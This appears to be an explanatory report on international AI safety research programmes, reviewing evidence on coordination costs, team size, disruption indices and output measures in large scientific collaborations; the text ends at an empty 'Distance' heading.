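# International research programmes on AI safety, and the evidence on large scientific collaborations

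## What shared research programmes are and how their output is judged

In a shared research programme, bodies from several countries pool people, money, equipment, data or judgement under common rules. Physicists have worked this way for decades, most visibly at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments, companies and universities now do part of their work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) this way, by testing models jointly, paying into common funds and writing joint assessments of the evidence. Some want to go further and build an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN. It remains open whether such programmes can combine expertise from many countries and disciplines, and whether they achieve more than separate teams would with the same people and money.

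AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the field's technical work into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Development covers methods for specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying the result. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience prepares institutions and infrastructure for the failures and misuse that still occur.

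AI safety research requires several kinds of knowledge. Researchers need to know enough biology to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, and enough about computer security to recognise a usable attack. Verification draws on mathematics. Trials of a chatbot's effect on mental health need people who can run clinical studies, and safety tests in many languages need people who speak them. No country or firm has all of this expertise. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore document, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei and of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes.

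Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure the reliability and security of AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight. But their document came out of a meeting that Singapore organised partly to encourage collaboration, and it contains no measurements of how well collaboration works. Scattered expertise is also a weaker argument for pooling resources than it looks, because a company can hire a virologist or pay a translator. The argument is stronger when a member holds something that others cannot easily buy, such as a government's classified knowledge of cyberattacks or a company's unreleased model.

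### Five forms of pooling

"International collaboration" covers arrangements that have little in common. Five of them matter for AI safety.

| Form | What the members pool | How closely they must work together |
|---|---|---|
| Common laboratory | Money, staff and equipment, under one management and usually on one site | Very closely, every day and for years |
| Distributed consortium | The labour, data and skills of separate institutions that carry out one research project by agreement | Closely, because each institution's part has to fit the others |
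| Joint test | Test questions, languages, technical staff and scoring, applied to the same AI models | Closely but for a short time; results compare only if everyone uses the same settings and scoring rules |
| Pooled fund | Money, and judgement about which proposals deserve it | Loosely; the funders agree on priorities, and the researchers they pay need never meet |
| Shared assessment | Judgement about evidence that already exists | Moderately; the authors must agree on a text but run no experiments together |

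These forms mix in practice. CERN is a common laboratory, but many of the physicists who use its accelerator work for universities that have formed consortia around particular experiments. National AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, have run joint tests while keeping their own staff and budgets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) is a shared assessment to which over 100 experts contributed. 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

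*From Shared Databases to Communities of Practice* (Bos, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2007) sorts long-distance scientific collaborations into seven types, including shared instruments, distributed research centres and community data systems. It has no separate type for pooled funds or shared assessments, both of which are prominent in AI safety.

The practical difference between the five forms is how often one member has to wait for another or redo work because of another. Two teams that draw on the same fund can work independently, but if they write parts of the same software, a change in one part may break the other. A loose arrangement therefore takes little effort to run, but it is unlikely to yield anything that depends on fitting many pieces together.

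### Coordination cost

Coordination cost is the time, money and quality that collaborators lose in dividing, aligning and joining work across people and institutions. In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) attribute it to the work of bridging institutional differences and geographic distance. In a later summary of research on distance, Cummings (2010) lists several forms it takes: less informal conversation, common ground and awareness of what colleagues are doing, and more delay, misunderstanding and distraction from local duties.

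The number of members affects coordination, as does the distance between them. If five institutions build a test of an AI model together, there are 10 pairs to keep aligned, each of which could misunderstand each other. With ten institutions there are 45 pairs, more than four times as many. In general, *n* institutions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each can pair with *n* − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice.

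The formula is familiar from software engineering, where Brooks used it in *The Mythical Man-Month* to explain why doubling the programmers on a project from three to six does not halve the time it takes. Workers reaping wheat can divide the field and need not talk, so twice as many finish in half the time. Other tasks have steps that must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten the schedule. Most software falls between these cases because people can divide the work but have to communicate about the parts. Brooks divides this added effort into training and coordination. Every newcomer needs training, so that effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. If every part of the work needs separate coordination with every other part, the coordination effort grows with the number of pairs.

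An invented example shows where this leads. Suppose each institution contributes 100 days of work a year, and each pair of institutions spends 5 of the programme's days on staying aligned. The useful work left over is

100*n* − 5 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 days.

Five institutions then deliver 450 useful days in total, ten deliver 775 and twenty deliver 1,050, but thirty deliver only 825. Useful work per institution falls steadily as members join, from 90 days with five members to 27.5 with thirty. The size at which the total starts to fall depends on the assumed 5 days per pair. If each pair needs only half a day, the total still rises when a thirty-first institution joins.

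Real programmes seldom maintain every possible link. They can use a hierarchy, in which one institution coordinates and the others deal only with it, so that ten institutions need 9 links instead of 45. They can also use a standard interface, an agreed format or specification that lets each member build its part without asking how the others build theirs. Large science groups are often "multiteam systems", or teams of teams, a term that the US National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) takes from organisational research. An earlier committee of the Academies advised leaders of dispersed groups to consider giving some tasks to semi-independent units at each site, so that people would not have to communicate constantly.

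These remedies have drawbacks too. A coordinating office can slow the work down, and the members of a team of teams may still pursue different goals. An interface works well only when its designers know in advance how the parts will fit together. Engineers who build a detector to a fixed design can know that fairly early, but researchers who are still working out how to measure deception in an AI model may not. If they set a standard too soon, it will lock in a poor method.

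Brooks's formula gives the largest number of pairs that might need coordination, but it does not measure how much effort each pair takes. He called his own best-known conclusion, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", an outrageous oversimplification. Evidence on research groups also suggests, though less strongly, that adding people has limited benefits. The literature review in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that groups seem too small below a threshold of about five to eight members, but finds no conclusive evidence that they become more efficient as they grow beyond it. Some of the studies it covers found no relation between size and productivity.

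### What counts as output

Papers are the easiest output to count, but the total depends on how credit is divided among authors. If a paper has ten authors, full counting credits each with one paper, while fractional counting credits each with a tenth. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Is big team research fair in national research assessments?*, applied both rules to the United Kingdom's 2021 assessment of university research. In some subjects the fractional total was as little as 10% of the full total. Institutions' average grades barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.98 between the two methods. The choice of rule therefore matters much more for claims about how much a group produces than for claims about the average quality of its work.

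Dividing credit for papers among their authors can make an apparent benefit of collaboration disappear. In *The impact of research collaboration on scientific productivity*, Lee and Bozeman (2005) studied 443 academic scientists at university research centres in the United States. Scientists with more collaborators published more papers when each paper counted in full for every author. When Lee and Bozeman divided each paper by its number of authors, the number of collaborators no longer predicted productivity. They add that some of the most important benefits may go to groups, institutions or whole fields, which a study of individuals would not detect.

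Specialists disagree on which counting rule is fair. According to *Bibliometrics for collaboration works* (2019), full counting penalises scientists in small collaborations, while full fractional counting would discourage the large ones that modern research needs. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) raises the possibility that fractional counting is neutral and full counting gives collaboration an unfair advantage. Fractional counting is the better guide to the narrower question of whether people produce more together than apart, because it does not credit a ten-author paper ten times, though it still assumes that all ten authors did equal work.

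Citations, the references that later papers make to a work, are a rough measure of its influence. A few famous papers can inflate a team's total, and the National Academies warn that citation counts do not necessarily reflect quality or innovation.

Many large projects aim to build something, such as a telescope, a software library or a dataset. The simplest way to judge them is to check whether the product exists and works. A count of papers can overlook years of this work. However, a finished dataset would pass this test even if nobody used it.

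Comparing a programme's time and cost with its plan shows whether it met its schedule and budget, but not whether these were sensible. A cautious plan is easy to meet, and a programme can finish on time by quietly dropping the difficult part. Costs are also hard to establish when members make in-kind contributions, which are parts, staff or computing time contributed instead of cash, because the central budget may omit much of what the programme used.

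Later use by others is the measure closest to what funders want, but it takes the longest to appear. In medical research, *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay before clinical studies cite a piece of work at about seven years. AI developers replace their models much faster than that, so a safety test could be obsolete before anyone could measure its influence this way. Evaluators of AI safety programmes will therefore need earlier signs of use, such as whether other institutes adopt a testing method.

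Funders of big facilities have met the same difficulty. The OECD's *Reference framework for assessing the scientific and socio-economic impact of research infrastructures* gives them a way to judge a facility against its own scientific and socio-economic objectives. The National Academies likewise reject any universal metric for science teams. This approach is sensible for evaluating a single programme, but it makes programmes harder to compare because each is judged by its own criteria.

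### The missing comparison

Even a perfect measure of output would not show whether sharing the work caused it. The National Academies write that team science often leads to results with greater impact than the work of single investigators. Part of this difference may be a selection effect, in which one form of organisation attracts stronger researchers or takes on easier problems. Successful scientists, for example, receive more invitations to collaborate, and if they would have published a great deal anyway, their record makes collaboration look more productive than it is.

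Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, examined this possibility in the careers of 26,876 Brazilian researchers. The average number of distinct co-authors rose in proportion to the number of papers raised to the power 1.3, so researchers with twice as many papers had about two and a half times as many co-authors. When the team grouped researchers by number of papers, the average number of co-authors and the spread around it followed one smooth curve, which a simple probability model reproduces. When they grouped the same researchers by number of co-authors, the numbers of papers were much less regular. They infer from this asymmetry that productivity more plausibly shapes collaboration than the reverse.

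The inference is only suggestive. Frota and colleagues used career totals, so they could not see whether collaboration or productivity came first, and they describe their method as a deliberately lightweight form of causal inference. Some of the pattern may be an artefact of counting, because each additional paper has its own list of co-authors. The sample included only researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. The pattern was clear in engineering, biology and the exact and earth sciences, but inconclusive in other fields. Earlier research is divided. A study of economists that Frota and colleagues cite found that co-authorship raised productivity, while a study of Italian scholars found that earlier productivity encouraged later collaboration and that only some kinds of collaboration then increased output.

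Selection can also make shared programmes look worse than they are. Governments tend to pool money for problems too large or too expensive for one laboratory. Such a project may run late because the problem is hard, and a single team might have failed altogether. Testing this would require giving a single team the same problem and the same resources, and nobody has done so for most large projects. The sequencing of the human genome is a rare exception, because a public consortium and a private company pursued it at the same time.

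Comparisons of productivity also depend on the measure of output and on whether it is calculated per project, per researcher or per dollar. A consortium of 50 researchers that publishes 20 papers has produced five times as much per project as a team of 5 that publishes 4, but half as much per researcher. Zheng and colleagues compared 1,594 in-house projects at the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, with 97,054 external projects that it funded at universities. In the early years of the data, the average in-house project produced more papers, but this lead had disappeared by 2020. Per dollar, the external projects produced more papers and citations, while the in-house projects produced more work that clinical studies later cited.

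To limit selection effects, Zheng and colleagues also paired each in-house project with the external project most similar in topic, earlier publications and earlier collaborations, and the pattern held. Their study compares two ways of funding research and provides no direct evidence about international programmes, but the same technique could help evaluate them. It needs hundreds of similar projects to choose from and cannot correct for unrecorded differences. Costs that fall outside the accounts also remain a problem. When Zheng and colleagues raised the universities' overhead costs by 30% to allow for spending that the agency does not reimburse, the external projects' advantage in papers shrank.

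## Coordination costs in 549 multi-university projects in the United States

In a series of studies, Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon University examined whether university research projects achieve less when their members work for several universities. The projects were all funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that supports research across most of the sciences. This shared funder makes them easier to compare than a handful of giant laboratories, each built for a different purpose. The projects were small, with about five investigators each, and all were American, but their members answered to different employers, as they do in every international programme.

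### What investigators reported

In *Collaborative research across disciplinary and organizational boundaries* (2005), Cummings and Kiesler studied 62 collaborations that one NSF programme supported in 1998 and 1999. They counted how many disciplines and universities each project's principal investigators (the scientists responsible for a grant) came from. Projects with more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those with fewer, but projects with more universities reported fewer positive outcomes and were significantly less well coordinated.

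Researchers at different universities must deal with separate administrations, even if they work in the same field and do not have to learn each other's vocabulary as a physicist and a biologist would. Some of the resulting obstacles have nothing to do with science. In an essay on organisation theory, Cummings and Kiesler describe a researcher who could not have needed equipment moved from a partner university on the same project because of accounting rules and legal barriers. They also mention universities whose teaching terms do not match, and partnerships in which only one university has an office that must evaluate intellectual property.

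In a 2007 study of 491 NSF projects, Cummings and Kiesler examined why projects with more universities reported fewer outcomes. Outcomes again meant what investigators said they had achieved, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. The coordination activities that stood out as predictors of these outcomes were dividing responsibility for tasks and transferring knowledge, including skills and results, between investigators. Projects with more universities did less coordinating.

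Cummings and Kiesler connected these findings using mediation analysis, a statistical method that tests whether one thing affects another through a third. The number of universities must predict both outcomes and coordination. The method then compares projects that coordinated to the same degree. If the number of universities no longer makes much difference to their outcomes, coordination accounts for the original gap. Cummings and Kiesler concluded that insufficient coordination explained why multi-university projects had fewer outcomes.

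Investigators in the dispersed projects seem to have spent less effort on coordination, and their results suffered. A simple model of coordination would instead predict that they spend more and more working days on staying aligned. A funder who looked only at hours spent in meetings would have judged the dispersed projects more efficient.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the statistics suggest. People who remember a project as a success may also remember it as well organised. A project that fails for scientific reasons gives its members little to meet about, in which case poor results would cause weak coordination, not the reverse. In *Science Policy Research Report*, a review of research on team size, Cummings (2018) graded the causal evidence in the field, including his own, and rated the evidence from both surveys as weak.

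### What the groups later published

Cummings gave a better grade, "moderate", to a later study that did not rely on investigators' opinions of their own success. In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013) followed 549 NSF research groups that differed in size and in their number of disciplines and institutions. They counted each group's publications and citations before its project started and again five to nine years later, to account for how productive its members already were.

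Larger groups were more productive than smaller ones, but an extra member added less output when the group spanned more institutions or disciplines. This does not by itself mean that mixed groups published less than others.

Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Invented numbers make it easier to see.

| Invented groups | 4 investigators | 8 investigators | Gain per added investigator |
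|---|---|---|---|
| One university | 8 papers | 16 papers | 2 papers |
| Four universities | 10 papers | 14 papers | 1 paper |

Each added investigator brings two more papers in the first row but only one more in the second. Both rows average 12 papers, so someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the number of universities made no difference.

This finding is narrower than those of the two surveys, in which projects with more universities reported fewer outcomes. In the study of 549 groups, those with more institutions gained less from each extra member, which could be true even if extra institutions made no difference on average.

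The two measures also differ in scope, since investigators in the surveys reported on new knowledge, tools and trained students, and a count of papers leaves much of that out. Cummings points out that some teams split the money once they have a grant and do their research separately. Members of such a team might each publish a respectable number of papers but report a disappointing project because the joint work never happened. Time may matter as well, since a collaboration that starts slowly can catch up over five to nine years.

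The weight each measure deserves depends on the programme's purpose. If a funder wants good papers from many places, the publication count is the more reliable guide, and by that measure extra institutions are more of a concern in a large group than in a small one. The surveys, though subjective, are more relevant when members must deliver a single working product, such as a shared test or a piece of software, because separate papers are no substitute for it.

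The study of 62 projects and the study of 549 asked different questions about disciplines. In 2005 Cummings and Kiesler asked whether projects with more disciplines did worse overall, and such projects appeared not to. In 2013 they and their colleagues asked whether having more disciplines changed how much a group gained from being larger, and it appeared to reduce the gain. Both findings would be right if a group of four from several disciplines did well while a similarly mixed group of twelve wasted much of its extra labour.

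The earlier result also needs some caution, because a study of only 62 projects could easily have missed a moderate penalty for combining fields. Cummings and Kiesler describe the projects in their two surveys as interdisciplinary, so the investigators had already chosen to work across fields. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about departments that are forced to do such work. The 2005 study suggests that mixing expertise from many fields is fairly safe in a small team, but it doesn't prove that doing so has no drawbacks.

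### What helped

In *Who collaborates successfully?* (2008), Cummings and Kiesler analysed 3,911 pairs of collaborators from the larger of their two surveys and found that prior experience with a partner partly reduces the barriers of distance and discipline. Pairs who had shared an earlier project had stronger working ties in the current one, and distance and disciplinary differences weakened those ties less.

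The analysis, however, measured how closely two people worked together, not what they produced. It is also subject to a selection effect. Scientists seldom return to a partner after a first project goes badly, so introducing two strangers a year early would probably achieve less than the comparison implies. A funder that favoured established partners would also shut out newcomers, which is a disadvantage for an international programme meant to bring in countries that have not taken part before.

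In the 62 collaborations, coordination methods that brought distant researchers together in person only slightly reduced the disadvantage of multi-university projects, so funding travel would not remove it. The 2007 results give more reason to put effort into dividing tasks, which costs little and which investigators can settle before the work begins, and into passing knowledge between sites once the work is under way.

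Several principal investigators told Cummings and Kiesler in interviews that most scientists never receive training in management, and the two conclude that scientists often learn to manage by trial and error. A leader who insists that members combine their work, instead of letting each site drift back to its own research, could plausibly remedy the failure shown in the surveys. The case for such a leader rests more on this reasoning and on experience than on measurement.

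Cummings recommends that funders ask applicants to justify the size of their team and, where a project spans several disciplines, institutions or dependent tasks, to explain how they will integrate the work. To test this, he proposes that an agency with several review panels randomly assign proposals either to panels that judge team size and integration plans or to panels that do not. The agency could then compare how well the projects perform.

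Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues conclude that diversity may be more useful in smaller, more cohesive units. Cummings gives the example of a funder who has $1.5 million left and can pay for one team of 15 or three teams of five. If the members can work fairly independently, he expects the large team to publish more because it can divide the labour. If they must integrate work across disciplines, institutions or tasks, he expects more from the three small teams. Much AI safety work looks like the second case, since a test that combines biology, security and machine learning is of little use until the parts work together. However, three small teams can also produce three results that nobody combines. Cummings's example is also a forecast, and he knew of no randomised trial that had varied the size of scientific teams.

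### Which projects get started

Without such a trial, the comparison depends on how projects came to have one university or several. Scientists choose their partners and agencies choose which proposals to fund, and these choices may bias the results in opposite directions.

In *Fast Success and Slow Failure*, Mors and Waguespack (2021) argue that people who expect a dispersed project to be troublesome will take it on only if the idea is unusually promising. They studied 5,250 teams, with 17,818 authors in total, that worked on technical standards for the internet from 1995 to 2003. The standards body recorded abandoned proposals as well as successful ones, which made it possible to measure how long each took to succeed or be abandoned. Teams spread over several organisations or places succeeded faster than others but took longer to give up on projects that failed. Mors and Waguespack infer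 that dispersed teams start with better projects but find it harder to abandon bad ones.

If the same is true of the NSF projects, the multi-university groups started with better ideas and still reported fewer outcomes, so coordination problems reduced their outcomes by more than it appears. Groups that were slow to abandon a failing project would also have lost time they could have spent on other work, which counts of papers do not measure.

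Cummings reports from his research with Kiesler that, among proposals reviewers had rated equally before the panel met, the funded ones had significantly more members and universities than the rejected ones. He takes this as a sign that large teams have an advantage before any research begins, which would make them look better in any sample of published work. Among funded projects, the same preference can make multi-university projects look worse. If panels accept multi-university proposals that they would have rejected from a single university, the weaker funded proposals will more often be multi-university ones. Selection, rather than distance, would then explain some of their poorer results.

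Most large studies of science define a team as the people listed on a paper, so they miss teams that published nothing. The NSF studies avoid this serious problem. Cummings and his colleagues began with funded projects, so a group that failed to publish could still count as evidence against the way it was organised. Author lists can also hide changes in membership. Cummings gives the example of a team that lists five authors at the end, although nine people belonged to it at one time or another.

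### How far the results reach

These studies cover only one country and one broad field, information technology. The universities shared a funder, a national legal framework and a working language, any of which an international programme might lack. Coordination across borders is probably harder, but these studies don't measure how much harder. The members of an AI safety programme may, however, have some advantages over these universities. A government institute can assign staff full time to a joint project, whereas a professor has to fit it around teaching and other grants.

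Size is the greater obstacle to applying these findings to large programmes. A pattern found in groups of about five may not hold in a laboratory of 500, which will have managers, engineers and administrators to do the work that the professors neglected. Cummings's review excluded groups of more than 15, and with them research centres, international networks and teams made up of other teams, which are the forms that most large shared programmes take.

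Multinational projects funded by the European Union come closer in this respect. The EU funds much of its collaborative research through multi-year framework programmes, which support consortia from different countries. In the first two years of the seventh programme, 2007 and 2008, an ordinary collaborative project had about 11 participants. *Scale and performance in publicly funded collaborative research and development* tests whether larger EU-funded projects perform better. It hypothesizes that performance follows an inverse U, rising with scale at first and then falling as the drawbacks of size outweigh the benefits.

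Medium-sized consortia did best on only one kind of result, the networks that a project helped its members to build. Neither the size of the consortium nor the project's budget had a statistically significant effect on scientific outputs, technological outputs or the members' capacity for research. Budget did matter for whether a project achieved its goals, but projects with medium-sized budgets did worst, the opposite of the predicted pattern.

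The study may have missed a real effect of size that was too small or too variable to detect. It also compares consortia only with other consortia, so it cannot show what a single institution would have done with the same money. The European Commission's calls for proposals largely set the limits on a consortium's size and membership, so a large consortium may reflect the topic of the call more than any judgement that the work needed so many partners. Even so, the result fits the American ones reasonably well. An agency has some evidence, up to a point, for adding partners to build an international network, but very little for adding them to get more science.

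## What millions of papers show about team size, distance and nationality

Databases of published papers cover far more teams than any study of funded projects can. They omit groups that published nothing and reduce a team to a list of authors, but they let researchers compare solo work with teams of many sizes across fields and decades. The best-known result from such data comes from a 2019 paper in *Nature*, in which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans argued that large teams develop existing ideas and small teams disrupt them. If they are right, a large shared programme is well suited to refining known methods but not to finding new ones. Other researchers have since disputed both their measure and their conclusion.

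### The disruption index

Citation counts do not show whether a paper displaces earlier work or builds on it. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an early version of the study, compares two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, by Bak and colleagues, proposed a model of how complex systems reach a critical state, and most papers that cite it do not cite the work it drew on. The other, by Davis and colleagues, reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of very cold matter, in sodium atoms, and papers that cite it almost always cite its predecessors too.

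The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, expresses this difference as a number:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Each term counts later papers:

- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

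The index runs from −1, for work that others always cite alongside its sources, to 1, for work that completely eclipses them.

Suppose that 10 later papers cite a hypothetical paper but none of its references (N_F), 5 cite both the paper and at least one of its references (N_B), and 85 cite only its references (N_R). The index is (10 − 5)/100, or 0.05. Now suppose that the paper had reported the same research with a longer reference list. Two of the 10 papers also cite one of the added references, so N_F falls to 8 and N_B rises to 7. Another 100 papers cite an added reference but not the paper itself, which raises N_R to 185. The index is now (8 − 7)/200, or 0.005, a tenth of its earlier value, although the research has not changed.

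Wu and his co-authors calculated the disruption index for papers, patents and software projects, covering more than 50 million items in the early version of the study and 65 million in the version *Nature* published. The index fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Some of this effect could arise because scientists do different kinds of research, and a massive experiment needs a large team. But when they compared the same scientist's work in teams of different sizes, allowing for the topic of each paper, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained.

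Even if this result is correct, it gives governments less reason to fund small teams than it seems to. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from several large government agencies, small teams were just as likely as large ones to develop their fields instead of disrupting them. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers may be responsible, or that a team may feel bound by the proposal it submitted. The general pattern also did not hold consistently in computing and engineering, where researchers often publish at conferences that the database did not cover. AI researchers publish this way too, so the finding is least secure in the field most relevant to AI safety.

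### Does the index penalise long reference lists?

*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists thirteen checks from the 2019 study. These include field, journal, decade and self-citation, but not the number of references, which is a serious omission because larger teams tend to cite more.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested the problem with articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which from 2011 also published long articles online only. Editors treated these submissions the same as ordinary ones, and the two groups had similar numbers of authors and citations, but the online articles had 39% more references. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for the entire average difference.

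Petersen and his co-authors analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. Once they allowed for references and citations, disruption scores rose slightly with team size. The scores of teams of 2 and 25 differed by 0.09 standard deviations, which they regard as noise. They also criticised the 2019 study for ranking papers by percentile. Most papers have disruption scores close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others.

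In their 2025 reply, Lin and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the length of time over which citations were counted. Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from a paper's first five years, and small teams often wait longer for recognition. Using the same statistical model, including its allowance for references, Lin and colleagues also found a positive slope after five years, but it became negative with ten or more years of citations. The slope also changed from positive to negative when they followed a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 for twenty years instead of five.

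In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie reopened the argument with data on 47 million publications. They found that the average disruption index drops steeply as the reference list grows to about 30 items, then levels off near zero. To see how much of this decline was mechanical, they shuffled the citations at random, which removes any real information about disruption, and about 85% of the decline remained.

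Solo papers have the shortest reference lists, so Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until every team size had the same distribution of reference counts, and recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, for thirty or without any limit.

But the deletions may have favoured large teams. A solo author who cites 20 works has chosen the 20 that seemed most relevant. A large team's list of 40, cut at random to 20, has probably lost some of the works that mattered most. Later papers that cited both the team's paper and a deleted work may now count as citing only the team's paper, which raises its score. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which cited works remain as well as how many, and describe the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not an estimate of cause and effect.

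### One reference at a time

In their second method, which avoids deletion, Huang and Xie score a paper against each of its references separately, as if it had cited nothing else, and average the results. Adding references therefore no longer lowers the score automatically. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the pattern holds in all four broad scientific domains they examined.

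The researchers tested the measure on six collections of celebrated research, including papers that won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. They calculated how often a randomly chosen paper from a collection outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The new measure ranked the celebrated paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 26% to 79% for the standard index.

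But celebrated papers are not always disruptive, as Lin, Yang and Wu pointed out the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Of the three, only Wu worked on the 2019 study. Their main example is the paper by Davis and colleagues on sodium atoms, which contributed to a Nobel Prize but extended an earlier success with rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on the new measure. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 scored below zero on the standard index, and all but one of those scored above zero on the new measure.

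A hypothetical paper with 100 citations and four references shows why. One reference is famous, and 90 of the 100 citing papers also cite it, as do 110 other papers. The other three references are obscure, and each has citations from only 5 of the 100 papers and from 15 others.

| Reference | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | (10 − 90)/(10 + 90 + 110) | −0.38 |
| Each of the three obscure ones | (95 − 5)/(95 + 5 + 15) | 0.78 |

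The average of the four scores is 0.49, which makes the paper look disruptive even though nine in ten papers that cite it also cite its famous predecessor. Huang and Xie also define a second version that gives heavily cited references more weight, under which this paper would score about −0.1, but their results on team size use the unweighted version.

The way the new measure is calculated also casts doubt on its validation. A paper can score below zero against a reference only if that reference has more than half as many citations as the paper. Prize-winning papers have so many citations that few of their references meet this condition, so the measure may identify them partly because they are highly cited. Larger teams also receive more citations on average, which could explain some of their apparent advantage in disruption. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references alone could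 not reproduce their success with the prize lists, but that does not rule out an effect of citations.

Lin and colleagues also make a more direct comparison in their 2026 reply. Among papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references, those by several authors were more likely than solo papers to score in the lowest 5% on the standard index, especially if they had ten or more authors. This comparison avoids deletion and supports the claim that large teams develop science. It is weaker evidence that large teams rarely disrupt science, because they could be overrepresented at both extremes of the index.

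The two sides even disagree about how the standard index behaves as reference lists grow. Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend, while Huang and Xie found a steep fall. Part of the conflict may come from their different samples, as the reply used 9.4 million journal articles. For now, the evidence that large teams often do strongly developmental work is reasonably good, but the claim that small teams are better at disruption depends on the choice of measure.

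Neither result shows a funder how large to make a consortium. Huang and Xie put every paper with ten or more authors into one group, so a paper with 12 authors counts the same as one from a collaboration of hundreds. They included only papers with at least one citation, which excluded 39% of solo papers but only 14.5% of those with ten or more authors. They also do not claim that adding authors makes research more disruptive, since large teams may have better resources or choose different topics.

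### Speed, citations and diminishing returns

Simpler measures give more consistent results. In *Faster alone vs. further together*, Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) studied 1,537,284 publications on 25 sudden events that they classed as societal crises, such as Hurricane Katrina, the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. Each event had a distinctive name and an approximate date when most people became aware of it, so the team could search for the name and count the days from that date until each paper appeared.

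Solo authors published about 100 days sooner than teams. Almost all of the delay appeared between solo authors and small teams. Teams of five to nine took only 12 days longer than small teams, and the largest teams were slightly faster than teams of five to nine. If coordination alone caused the delay, we would expect it to keep growing with team size. Another possible explanation is that solo papers include more commentaries and other short pieces, which take less time to write.

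Teams received more attention for their work.

| Authors | Average scholarly citations | Average news mentions | Average mentions in policy documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.08 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 2–4 | 15.11 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 5–9 | 24.95 | 1.27 | 0.10 |

The gains diminished as teams grew. A logarithmic curve fitted best, which means that each doubling of a team, whether from 1 author to 2 or from 10 to 20, was associated with roughly the same increase in impact. The advantage of medium-sized teams disappears if we divide the citations among the authors. Papers with at least five authors averaged 24.95 citations, which is at most about 5 per author, compared with 6.08 for a solo author. Dividing citations assumes that each author spent as much time on the paper as a solo author would have, which is often untrue.

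Team size was also a poor predictor of speed. Coles and colleagues compared it with 12 other characteristics, and it ranked eleventh. Ratings of the government in the corresponding author's country, particularly of its effectiveness, ranked first. The best predictor of citations was the corresponding author's publication record. The benefit of a larger team also varied considerably from one crisis to another.

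Coles and colleagues do not claim that adding authors improves a paper. Promising ideas may attract more collaborators, and large teams may have better connections for publicising ordinary work.

### Whether collaboration makes researchers productive

The Brazilian study by Frota and colleagues raises the same doubt about whole careers. It suggested that productivity shapes collaboration more than the reverse. They also tested both directions with data simulated from a simple probability distribution. The simulated numbers of co-authors matched the real ones well, but the simulated numbers of publications did not.

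This test depends heavily on the distribution they chose. They used the same one in both directions to treat the two hypotheses alike, but publication counts might follow a different distribution even if collaboration did cause them. In that case, the poor match would show only that the model was wrong.

Frota and colleagues therefore looked for a second sign that success in publishing leads to further success. If it does, researchers who start out at similar levels should become more unequal over their careers. The team grouped researchers by years since the doctorate and found that inequality in publications rose steadily from the younger groups to the older ones. Inequality in the number of co-authors was higher overall but rose much less regularly. This agrees with the first result and does not rely on the same probability model. However, the older groups are different people from the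 younger ones, so some of the pattern could reflect changes in Brazilian science between generations.

If productive researchers attract more partners, rather than becoming productive because of them, paying people to form larger networks may lengthen author lists without adding much research. The Brazilian evidence suggests that this is a real risk, mainly in laboratory-based fields. But that evidence concerns networks built up over whole careers, and a particular project may still be impossible without partners.

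### Distance

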